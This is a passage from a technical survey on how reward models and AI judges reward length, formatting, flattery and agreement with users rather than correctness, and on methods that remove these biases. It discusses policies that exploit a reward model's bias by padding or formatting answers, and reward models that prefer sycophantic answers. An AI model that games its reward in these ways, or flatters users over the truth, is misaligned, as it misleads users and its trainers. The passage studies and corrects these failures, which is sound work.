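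Changing tone can violate the fixed-content condition more seriously. One answer in the published samples listed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" provide. Asked for a negative version, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The score returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although GPT-4o had reversed the claim.

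### Presentation against correctness

Another design tests whether presentation or a known error matters more to a judge. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to 40 general questions and edited them by hand where necessary. The answers differed in factual errors, language mistakes and length (about 100 or 50 words). Crowd workers, experts with at least a master's degree, and two AI judges compared them in pairs. The table gives Elo ratings for six of the twelve kinds.

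| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

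The major errors were easy to notice, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowd workers still rated answers with such errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means an expected 58% of the votes between the two. GPT-4 rated them below short correct answers but above correct but ungrammatical ones. The experts rated both kinds of correct answer well above those with major errors. However, they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, about 33 for each kind of answer, so their ratings are rough.

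The crowd's ratings are close together partly because its votes were noisy. Its agreement with the experts was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and random voting pulls all ratings towards the same value. But noise alone would not explain why every group of judges rated the long version above the short one in all six pairs. Some of that preference is reasonable, because the AI judges' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion and a 50-word answer usually contains less information than a 100-word one.

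Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, which helped GPT-4 a lot. On accuracy, it rated short correct answers above longer ones with several minor errors (1158 to 993), and ungrammatical correct answers above well-written ones with major errors (1018 to 794). Its overall verdicts had put both pairs in the opposite order. But grammatical mistakes still lowered its accuracy rating of a correct answer by 182 points. Separate verdicts did little for the crowd, whose accuracy ratings for short answers were 963 when they were correct and 955 when they contained major errors. This suggests that asking voters about accuracy separately isn't enough for a public arena. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference.

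*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a similar test for reward models. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct or appropriate answer and a faulty one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Each version of the good answer is compared with each version of the bad one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the good answer higher.

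| Reward model | Good answer more elaborate | Same style | Bad answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of nearly 40 reward models, but when the bad answer was more elaborate, its accuracy was below chance, at 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the good answer was plainer. A high score on such comparisons can therefore come from a bias against elaborate answers, and does not by itself show that a reward model ignores style.

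These figures show that presentation and detail together can outweigh an error, but they don't isolate the effect of formatting. The concise answers are summaries, and the good ones for chat prompts average 40 tokens, compared with 351 for the detailed plain-text versions. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to remove markdown without altering the content, but the good answers to safety prompts shrank from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the loss of markup is likely to explain. Still, extra detail doesn't justify preferring a wrong mathematics solution to a correct one. *RM-Bench* remains in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026).

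### Where people and models differ

A reward model or judge that prefers longer or better-formatted answers isn't necessarily wrong if people prefer them too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared model preferences with human ones. The study used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models and three AI judges evaluated the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict was taken as the human preference.

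- *Lists:* the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.
- *Jargon and vagueness:* the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, and chose the altered version far more often than people did.
- *Flattery:* the AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half of the time.
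- *Length:* the models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and the AI judges' disagreement with people was among their largest for any feature.

Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This figure probably overstates their errors, because when people are evenly split, the majority of three votes is nearly random, and even a perfect model would disagree with it about half of the time.

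The result for lists looks very different from LMSYS's regression, in which lists were worth only about 5 rating points, but both can be right. When two answers have the same content, a voter has little to go on except the list, so even a mild preference can produce a lopsided result. In an arena, voters also weigh differences in accuracy, completeness and tone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that lists win votes than of how many they win in ordinary battles.

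Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested a remedy by fine-tuning the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of the five features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and disagreement on vagueness fell by 22.8 points. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before fine-tuning, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery somewhat less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. This over-adjustment was measured against human judgments rather than inferred from a regression.

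### Trials with human raters

LMSYS and its successor do not appear to have published any of the randomised trials that LMSYS had hoped to run. Chen and colleagues' April 2025 work on emoji and tone was another regression. Arena's research posts from November 2025 to November 2026 cover topics such as AI judges' preference for their own answers, but none reports a trial of length or formatting.

Such a trial would be valuable because the observational results conflict. In LMSYS's votes, a one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 49,383 votes on 51 models, collected up to June 2026, and finds 4% lower odds for a similar lead in verbosity after accounting for which model wrote each answer. The measures differ, since Prolific used an AI judge to score verbosity, and the judge may have scored wordiness more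 than length. In the same votes, flattery was associated with 12% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. That would raise the chance of winning an even match to only about 53%, an effect too small to rule out with Bharadwaj and colleagues' 100 pairs.

Comparing two answers from the same model rules out confounding by differences between models, but not by differences in content, which are the main confounder. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated pairs of samples from a single model, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length was still associated with 1.84 more rating points. The study did not hold content fixed, so the longer samples may also have contained more information.

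*JudgmentBench* (2026) came closer to an experiment on length. In its original comparisons, choosing the longer output would have picked the one intended to be better 99.3% of the time, while people picked it 66.9% of the time. To break this link between length and intended quality, the researchers brought annotators back and showed them the original excellent output next to a new, longer competitor, in random order. But the competitor was newly written text, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't separate length bias from substantive quality.

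The clearest experimental evidence on length concerns trust rather than preference. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of an AI system's explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A preference vote could not have shown this difference.

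Adding an explanation to a model's answer can raise people's accuracy when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants more likely to submit the model's answer in both cases. Participants who saw an explanation were right 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong.

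Content is easiest to hold fixed when the feature being tested lies outside the text, because nothing is rewritten and there are no rewriting errors to cancel out. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) gave 556 people and 13 AI models literary passages with no author labels, true labels or swapped labels. The label "human" raised people's preference for a passage by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with AI judges. In one test, the researchers include a note claiming that 80% of earlier readers preferred one text and 20% the other, then swap the percentages.

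An arena could test markdown almost as cleanly by removing the markup from randomly chosen answers before voters see them.

### Edits that cannot be neutral

Formatting can change how useful an answer is even when the words stay the same. Someone repairing a bicycle may find a numbered list easier to follow than a paragraph because it shows how many steps there are and where each one starts. If people prefer the list, the experiment proves that the list caused their preference, but not that the preference is a bias. To test whether it is, a researcher would have to measure something besides votes, such as whether readers complete the repair or how quickly they find a particular fact.

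Adding length usually adds content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates its length edit with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version is wordy, but it also adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. People who prefer it may want that information. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) has the same problem. Raters found advice that people had posted on Reddit clearer, more supportive and more effective after a language model rewrote it, but the rewrites were also longer. Mathematics problems are better for testing length, because a researcher can check that the short and long solutions are both correct.

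Vagueness is an even clearer case of a change to content, because making an answer vague means removing specific claims. A reward model that penalises vagueness is judging content, and a control that removed the penalty would make the model worse.

Hedging is especially hard to control for because it changes how much certainty an answer expresses. "The answer is Canberra" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" name the same city with different degrees of certainty. *One Bias After Another* therefore includes hedging in its ideal ranking, which runs from best to worst as a direct correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models it tested departed from this order by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one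 by an average of 22.6%.

A hedge should thus lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A style regression with a single coefficient for hedging can't represent this, because the coefficient has the same sign for both. Setting the effect to zero would also be wrong, because a wrong answer that honestly admits doubt would then score no higher than a confident one. The correction has to depend on whether the answer is right, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

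## Separating style from quality in preference data and reward training

Preference labels don't record why an answer won, so a reward model trained on them can learn the annotators' taste for length or formatting. Developers can try to prevent this by finding out what the annotators rewarded, then changing the data or how the reward model learns from it.

### What the annotators rewarded

The usual tool is a version of the arena regression that leaves out the model scores and uses only features of the answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied it to 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected. For each of about two dozen features, such as truthfulness, empathy, authority and agreement with the user's views, they asked GPT-4 which answer had more of it. They then fitted

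P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though authority sometimes beat it, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

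The high rank of agreement comes from comparing the combined effect of two features with the effects of single features. GPT-4 judged agreement with the user's stated views and with their implied views separately, but the regression could not reliably separate the two coefficients, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect. They also did not measure length directly, only related features such as "concise" and "rigorous". To see how much a missing variable might matter, they dropped each measured feature in turn and found similar trends. This result is reassuring only if length matters no more than the features they dropped.

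A good answer agrees with the user when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid in three datasets, including HH-RLHF. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate. A control that removed the whole effect of agreement would therefore also penalise models for confirming true claims.

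A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how easily agreement gets mixed up with other qualities. They wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception, and scored the answers with the reward model behind Claude 2. It preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the bare correction explained nothing. Much of the 95% was probably a preference for an explanation over none, since a correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually won. Even on the hardest misconceptions, it lost only 45% of the time.

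### Features that nobody chose in advance

A regression on chosen features can miss whatever the researchers didn't think of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features instead:

1. Convert both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any pair.
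3. Ask GPT-5 to describe each feature from examples, and drop descriptions that don't match the feature on new pairs.
4. Regress the annotators' choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness might dominate those choices. These are some of the results for the rest:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
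|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Preferences differ so much between datasets that a tone correction fitted to one could do harm in another. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Annotators within a dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs did far worse than answers with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

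The sustainability result shows how a coefficient can mislead. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts and that the annotators had rejected answers that went off topic. The coefficient alone suggests that the annotators disliked environmentalism, though three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

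A reward model could still learn a general dislike of sustainability from these pairs and apply it to a question about recycling. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices, so such coefficients are more useful for predicting what a reward model might learn than for deciding what to remove. The coefficients are also approximate, because each regression controls only for length. GPT-5's descriptions of the features are loose too, with an average correlation of only 0.33 between a feature and its description.

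Even so, the method can find labels that a developer may want to change. The refusal feature identified pairs in which one model refused a harmful request, the other complied, and voters chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues made their own judgment that these votes were wrong, reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its other scores hardly changed.

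### A few hundred pairs can create a preference

A bias can affect a reward model even when it is rare in the data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example with bold text or lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one won. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs per format, in which the answers again differed only in formatting.

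| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers the bold version | Prefers the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. They probably have so much influence because both answers in each pair have the same content, so only formatting can explain the label. The deletions also removed every pair in which a formatted answer lost. An ordinary dataset would include such pairs, which would counteract the added ones, so 0.7% might have less effect there.

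As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with lists, the percentages show how often the reward model scores formatted answers higher, not how much higher. But policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained on one fixed batch.

### How the loss absorbs length

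A standard reward model minimises this loss over the preference pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward of winner − reward of loser)

Suppose that the reward is an estimate of quality plus c × length. Each training step then changes c in proportion to

(1 − predicted chance that the winner wins) × (length of winner − length of loser)

The length coefficient c increases when the longer answer wins and decreases when the shorter one wins, with larger changes when the result is surprising. These changes cancel out when c accounts for how often longer answers win beyond what the quality estimate already explains. Length is much easier for a network to detect than correctness, so early in training, or with a small model, the quality estimate may explain very little.

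Suppose that answers 100 tokens longer than their rivals win 60% of the time and the reward model has no other information. It will learn a reward of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 per 100 extra tokens. A policy trained against this reward can gain about 2 points by writing 500 extra tokens, which raises its predicted odds of winning to more than 7 to 1, even if no annotator saw two answers that differed that much in length.

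In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. That improvement was measured as a preference win rate, so the longer answers may have been more useful, or the judge may also have been biased toward length.

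Penalising long answers while training the policy reduces extreme dependence on length but often makes the training less effective, according to *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep length out of the reward itself.

### Balancing the data

The simplest control changes only the training pairs. In the version that Bu and colleagues took from Singhal and colleagues, the developer groups pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and balances each group so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. If the longer answer won 60 of 100 pairs in a group, dropping 20 of those 60 leaves 40 wins on each side, so length alone no longer predicts which answer wins.

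This works if the extra wins came from a taste for length and length is otherwise unrelated to quality. If the longer answers won because they were better, balancing creates a new bias. Dropping a third of the longer answers' wins multiplies their odds of winning by two-thirds, whatever the quality of the two answers:

log-odds that the longer answer wins = its quality advantage + ln(2/3) = its quality advantage − 0.41

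A reward model that fits the balanced data perfectly will therefore learn true quality plus a penalty of 0.41 for being longer. In those data, a longer answer of equal quality wins only 40% of the time, because deleting comparisons that the longer answer won removed evidence that thorough answers are good but left all the evidence that some long answers are bad.

### A length term in direct preference optimisation

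Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference data, so it has no separate reward model whose data or structure a developer could correct. Its implied reward for an answer is β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability), where β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the starting model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead added a length term to the training loss.

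The term follows from a change of goal. Let the policy aim for the reward minus α for every token. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^((reward − α × length)/β)

Solving for the reward gives β × log(policy's probability / starting probability) + α × length, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, which leaves

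loss = −log sigmoid(implied reward of winner − implied reward of loser + α × (length of winner − length of loser))

This has the same form as style control, with α in place of the length coefficient γ. With α at 0.0041 per token, length alone contributes 0.41 when the winner is 100 tokens longer, so the policy learns less from that win, and −0.41 when the winner is 100 tokens shorter, so the policy learns more.

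The developer chooses α, whereas γ in an arena is estimated from the votes. An α large enough to cancel the whole advantage of long answers will over-adjust if long answers win partly because they are more complete. Using one α for every prompt also assumes that an extra sentence is worth the same in a tutorial as in a reply to a yes-or-no question.

### Separate heads for length and quality

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, that share the same underlying network. During training, their sum has to predict the preferences, while an extra term steers length into one head and out of the other:

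loss = −log sigmoid((quality + length score of winner) − (quality + length score of loser)) + λ × (|correlation of quality score with token count| − correlation of length score with token count)

After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy against the quality head alone.

The extra term treats quality and length as uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the quality head loses the part of quality that length predicts. With a true correlation of 0.5, for example, the best score uncorrelated with length would correlate with true quality at only √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. That loss may still be acceptable if the alternative is a policy that pads every response.

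The term can also fail to remove a preference for length, because it measures the correlation between score and length across answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens and another has answers of 400 and 500. Scores of 0 and 1 for the first pair and −1/3 and 2/3 for the second have zero correlation with length, yet the longer answer scores higher in both pairs. The preference loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

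Zhang and colleagues adapted the two heads to formatting by replacing the token count with a count of bold words or list items. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers in some datasets, so many training batches contain none and the correlation is unstable. They therefore grouped the pairs that contain bold text and skipped the correlation term elsewhere. The reward model then averaged 85.6 instead of 76.1 over the four categories of RewardBench, a standard test.

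Controlling for both formats reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. The average RewardBench score was 85.7, slightly above the uncorrected model's 84.5. Deleting every pair that contained either format removed the preferences just as well, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered the score to 78.4.

These scores don't show that the control preserved real differences in quality, because before testing, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which only one answer had the bold text or list. This kept formatting bias out of the results, but it also removed the cases in which a list might have made one answer better.

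### Learned separation

ODIN needs to know in advance which feature to remove. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the network's internal representation of an answer into a relevant part and an irrelevant part. Only the relevant part can affect the reward. The training objective is

preference loss + λ₁ × information in relevant part + λ₂ × reconstruction error + λ₃ × information in irrelevant part − λ₄ × adversary's loss

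- *Information penalties* discourage either part from storing more than it needs.
- *Reconstruction error* is low when the two parts together still contain the original representation, which prevents the network from simply throwing information away.
- *The adversary* is a second predictor that tries to guess the annotators' choices from the irrelevant part. The network learns to make it fail, which pushes anything that predicts preferences out of that part.

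The method assumes that what matters to annotators can be separated from what doesn't, but it relies only on the labels to tell which is which. If annotators reward padding, padding predicts their choices, and the adversary removes it from the irrelevant part like any other predictive signal. The objective therefore cannot guarantee as much as the word "causal" in the title implies.

The test results are better than this objection suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. When only one answer had the phrase, that answer won 94% of the time, so the phrase was a strong cue for a reward model to learn. On a test set where the phrase was uninformative, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data. The new method lost 1.7 points,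 perhaps because its information penalties discouraged storing the phrase. Without those penalties, accuracy fell to 46%, which is below chance.

Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is much easier to separate from content than real agreement with the user. Their length test is also limited, because they ran it only on mathematics, where the ordinary reward model penalised long solutions, the opposite of the usual bias in chat. The new method gave nearly the same average reward to preferred solutions of every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups against 0.12 for ODIN. It was also more accurate than ODIN at picking the better solution, by 1.3 points on familiar problem sets and 2.4 on new ones. Ignoring length is a sensible goal when a solution is either right or wrong, but less clearly so for advice or explanations.

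### The cost of removing length

Bu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that these controls can overcorrect. They tested balancing, ODIN and their own adaptive method against an ordinary reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors when the longer answer won |
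|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing and ODIN removed the link between reward and length, but errors more than doubled on pairs where people chose the longer answer, and overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. The error rates imply that people preferred the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have been about as accurate as either method.

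The doubling is weaker evidence against the correction than it appears. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if annotators chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" otherwise, regardless of whether the prompt needed a long answer. A reward model that relies less on length will almost inevitably make more mistakes in the first group and fewer in the second, even if it has lost only a bias. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, but it has the same weakness. If annotators sometimes chose an answer merely because it was long, a perfectly corrected model would also lose accuracy, because its rankings would differ from those labels.

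The policies trained against these reward models are therefore worth a look. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model:

| Policy | Average answer length | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 198 | 16% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 28% |

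Balancing made answers much shorter than they were before reward training, as expected if it had created a length penalty. The policy also lost clearly. Where people had preferred the longer answer, it won only 20% of comparisons and lost 56%. GPT-4o may share the usual bias toward long answers, which would exaggerate the loss. But even where people had preferred the shorter answer, the policy won 30% of comparisons and lost 34%, so its answers had probably become worse as well as shorter.

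ODIN's policy results are more encouraging than its accuracy. Its policy wrote answers only 4% longer than the model did before reward training, yet it came close to matching the ordinary policy. The model before reward training lost badly to that ordinary policy, so most of the benefit of reward training seems to have survived without the extra length.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the data. On RM-static, a set of multi-turn conversations, balancing and ODIN cut the correlation between reward and length by roughly half or more, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. On Stack, a set of technical questions, accuracy fell by more than 6 points. Good technical answers may need the extra length more often, or the Stack annotators may have preferred longer answers more strongly.

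### Letting the prompt decide

Bu and colleagues' remedy keeps ODIN's two heads but doesn't discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

The three heads are trained together so that the combined reward, the quality score and the length score each predict the preferences. A correlation term like ODIN's keeps length out of the quality score, and another term discourages the quality and length heads from using the same internal features. The weight could then be large for a request for a simple explanation of a broad subject and small for a narrow factual question.

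The adaptive model no longer assumes that length never adds value, but it still treats quality as uncorrelated with length until the third head adds length back. To check whether the weights were sensible, the researchers took questions from four Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. Across the forums, the adaptive model's reliance on length tracked people's more closely than ODIN's, which was low in all four.

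The adaptive model was more accurate than balancing and ODIN in all five tests, which covered three datasets and three base models. It beat the ordinary reward model in only two, by 1.0 point on WebGPT and 1.7 on RM-static, and was 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate in the other three. It is therefore more useful for reducing reliance on length with less loss of accuracy than the other two methods than for improving accuracy.

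Its lead over the ordinary policy, 37% to 28%, is also uncertain. All the percentages for the two groups of prompts are even numbers, which suggests 50 comparisons in each group and 100 in total. If so, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter to a third of the time. Balancing's loss, 25% to 45%, would be much less likely to arise by chance.

A more basic limit of the adaptive weights is that they are learned from the same labels as everything else. If annotators overvalue length on legal questions because a long answer looks expert, the third head will learn to reward length on legal questions. Learning where longer answers are actually better would require evidence from outside the preferences. Bu and colleagues also measured only length and win rates, so their results don't show whether the policies made up for the lost reward with other features, such as a more confident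 tone. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to tell whether a bias had been removed, moved elsewhere or over-corrected. All the methods here require training a new model, which is a reason to consider correcting the scores of an existing reward model instead.

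## Correcting the scores of a trained reward model

Some corrections to an existing reward model need only its scores. Others change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when scoring an answer.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character in the response. The right amount is hard to choose, because reward models score on different scales and the relationship between reward and length is rarely linear. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which this relationship flattened out beyond roughly 100 tokens.

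Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the relationship from the scores instead. They treat each reward as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length, and use locally weighted regression to find the bias:

1. Score a large set of answers and record their lengths in characters.
2. For a given length, take the answers closest to it in length and fit a straight line through their rewards, giving the closest answers the most weight. The height of the line at that length is the expected reward.
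3. Repeat the fit with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from the line.
4. Subtract the expected reward from each answer's actual reward.

The weight in step 2 is (1 − (distance / largest distance)³)³. If the neighbourhood extends 500 characters, an answer 100 characters away gets a weight of 0.98 and one 400 characters away gets 0.12. The method needs no preference labels, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor.

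In this invented example, the expected reward is 1.0 at 500 characters and 2.2 at 1,500.

| Answer | Length | Reward | Expected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Long | 1,500 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Both answers score above the average for their length, but the short one does so by a wider margin. Correcting for length therefore turns the long answer's lead of 0.8 into a deficit of 0.4 and raises the short answer's predicted chance of winning from 31% to 60%.

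That verdict is right only if answers of 1,500 characters are, on average, no better than answers of 500. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the expected difference in true quality between two answers is zero, whatever their lengths. If the longer answers were better by 0.5 on average, only 0.7 of the 1.2 gap in expected reward would be bias, and the long answer should still win by 0.1. A flexible curve removes everything that length predicts, so it can over-adjust more than a straight line would when length does predict quality.

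The assumption can also fail in the other direction. In the data behind *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), long answers were less often correct. The paper's correction therefore measures length bias with correctness held fixed, so that it doesn't cancel the penalty long answers receive for being wrong more often.

Across 33 reward models, local regression raised scores on RewardBench by 2.93 points on average. The best variant, which applied a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before the regression, raised them by 3.11 points. The fixed penalty alone raised them by 2.18. Local regression also reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02.

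The benchmark probably accounts for part of these gains. Always picking the shorter answer gives 60% accuracy on RewardBench and 90% on its "Chat Hard" category, so lowering the rewards of long answers will often help regardless of why they were high. Huang and colleagues found that subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect gained more than subtracting the effect alone (3.14 points against 2.93), although it left the reward models with a preference for short answers. Gains on RewardBench are therefore poor evidence that average quality is the same at every length.

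As a better test, Huang and colleagues labelled preference pairs with the original and corrected rewards, then trained two language models on them with DPO. The average score on eight standard benchmarks fell in all four combinations of language model and reward model, but it fell less with the corrected rewards. For Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, the average fell from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original rewards and to 61.9 with the corrected ones, which also led to answers 22% shorter. The fixed penalty preserved benchmark scores about as well, so using the flexible curve may matter less for this purpose than having some correction.

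The same regression can correct for other features. Correcting for markdown alone gained 1.86 points on RewardBench, and correcting for markdown and length together gained 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. A harder problem is that the curve pools answers to different prompts. In a best-of-N re-test, *One Bias After Another* found that the correction nearly removed the correlation between reward and length across prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt.

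### Removing a direction from the activations

Most reward models finish by taking a weighted sum of their last activations. If h is the list of activations for an answer and w the list of weights, the reward is w · h plus a constant. *One Bias After Another* corrects h before this step.

To find the part of h that represents verbosity, the researchers took pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one verbose. They averaged the activations of each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction, p. They then project this direction out of every answer's activations:

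corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h is how far the answer lies along the direction, and α is the strength of the correction, normally 1. When the last step is a weighted sum, the effect on the reward is

corrected reward = reward − α × (p · h) × (w · p)

Suppose that p · h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one, and that w · p is 0.5. The correction then subtracts 1.5 from the verbose answer's reward and 0.5 from the concise one's. If the reward model penalises verbosity, w · p is negative and the same formula raises the verbose answer's reward, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the model favours or penalises verbosity.

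This method assumes that the extra explanation in the verbose solutions adds no value, which is reasonable for checking arithmetic but less so for teaching it. Because both solutions in each pair are correct, it doesn't need the broader assumption that long answers in general are no better than short ones. Only the verbose solution in each pair is a rewrite, so the direction may also include traces of the rewriter's style, a problem that Reber and colleagues' double rewriting was meant to solve.

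The researchers tested the correction on grade-school mathematics problems, using three solutions to each. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution into a verbose version (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was the original or the verbose version. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution.

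| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
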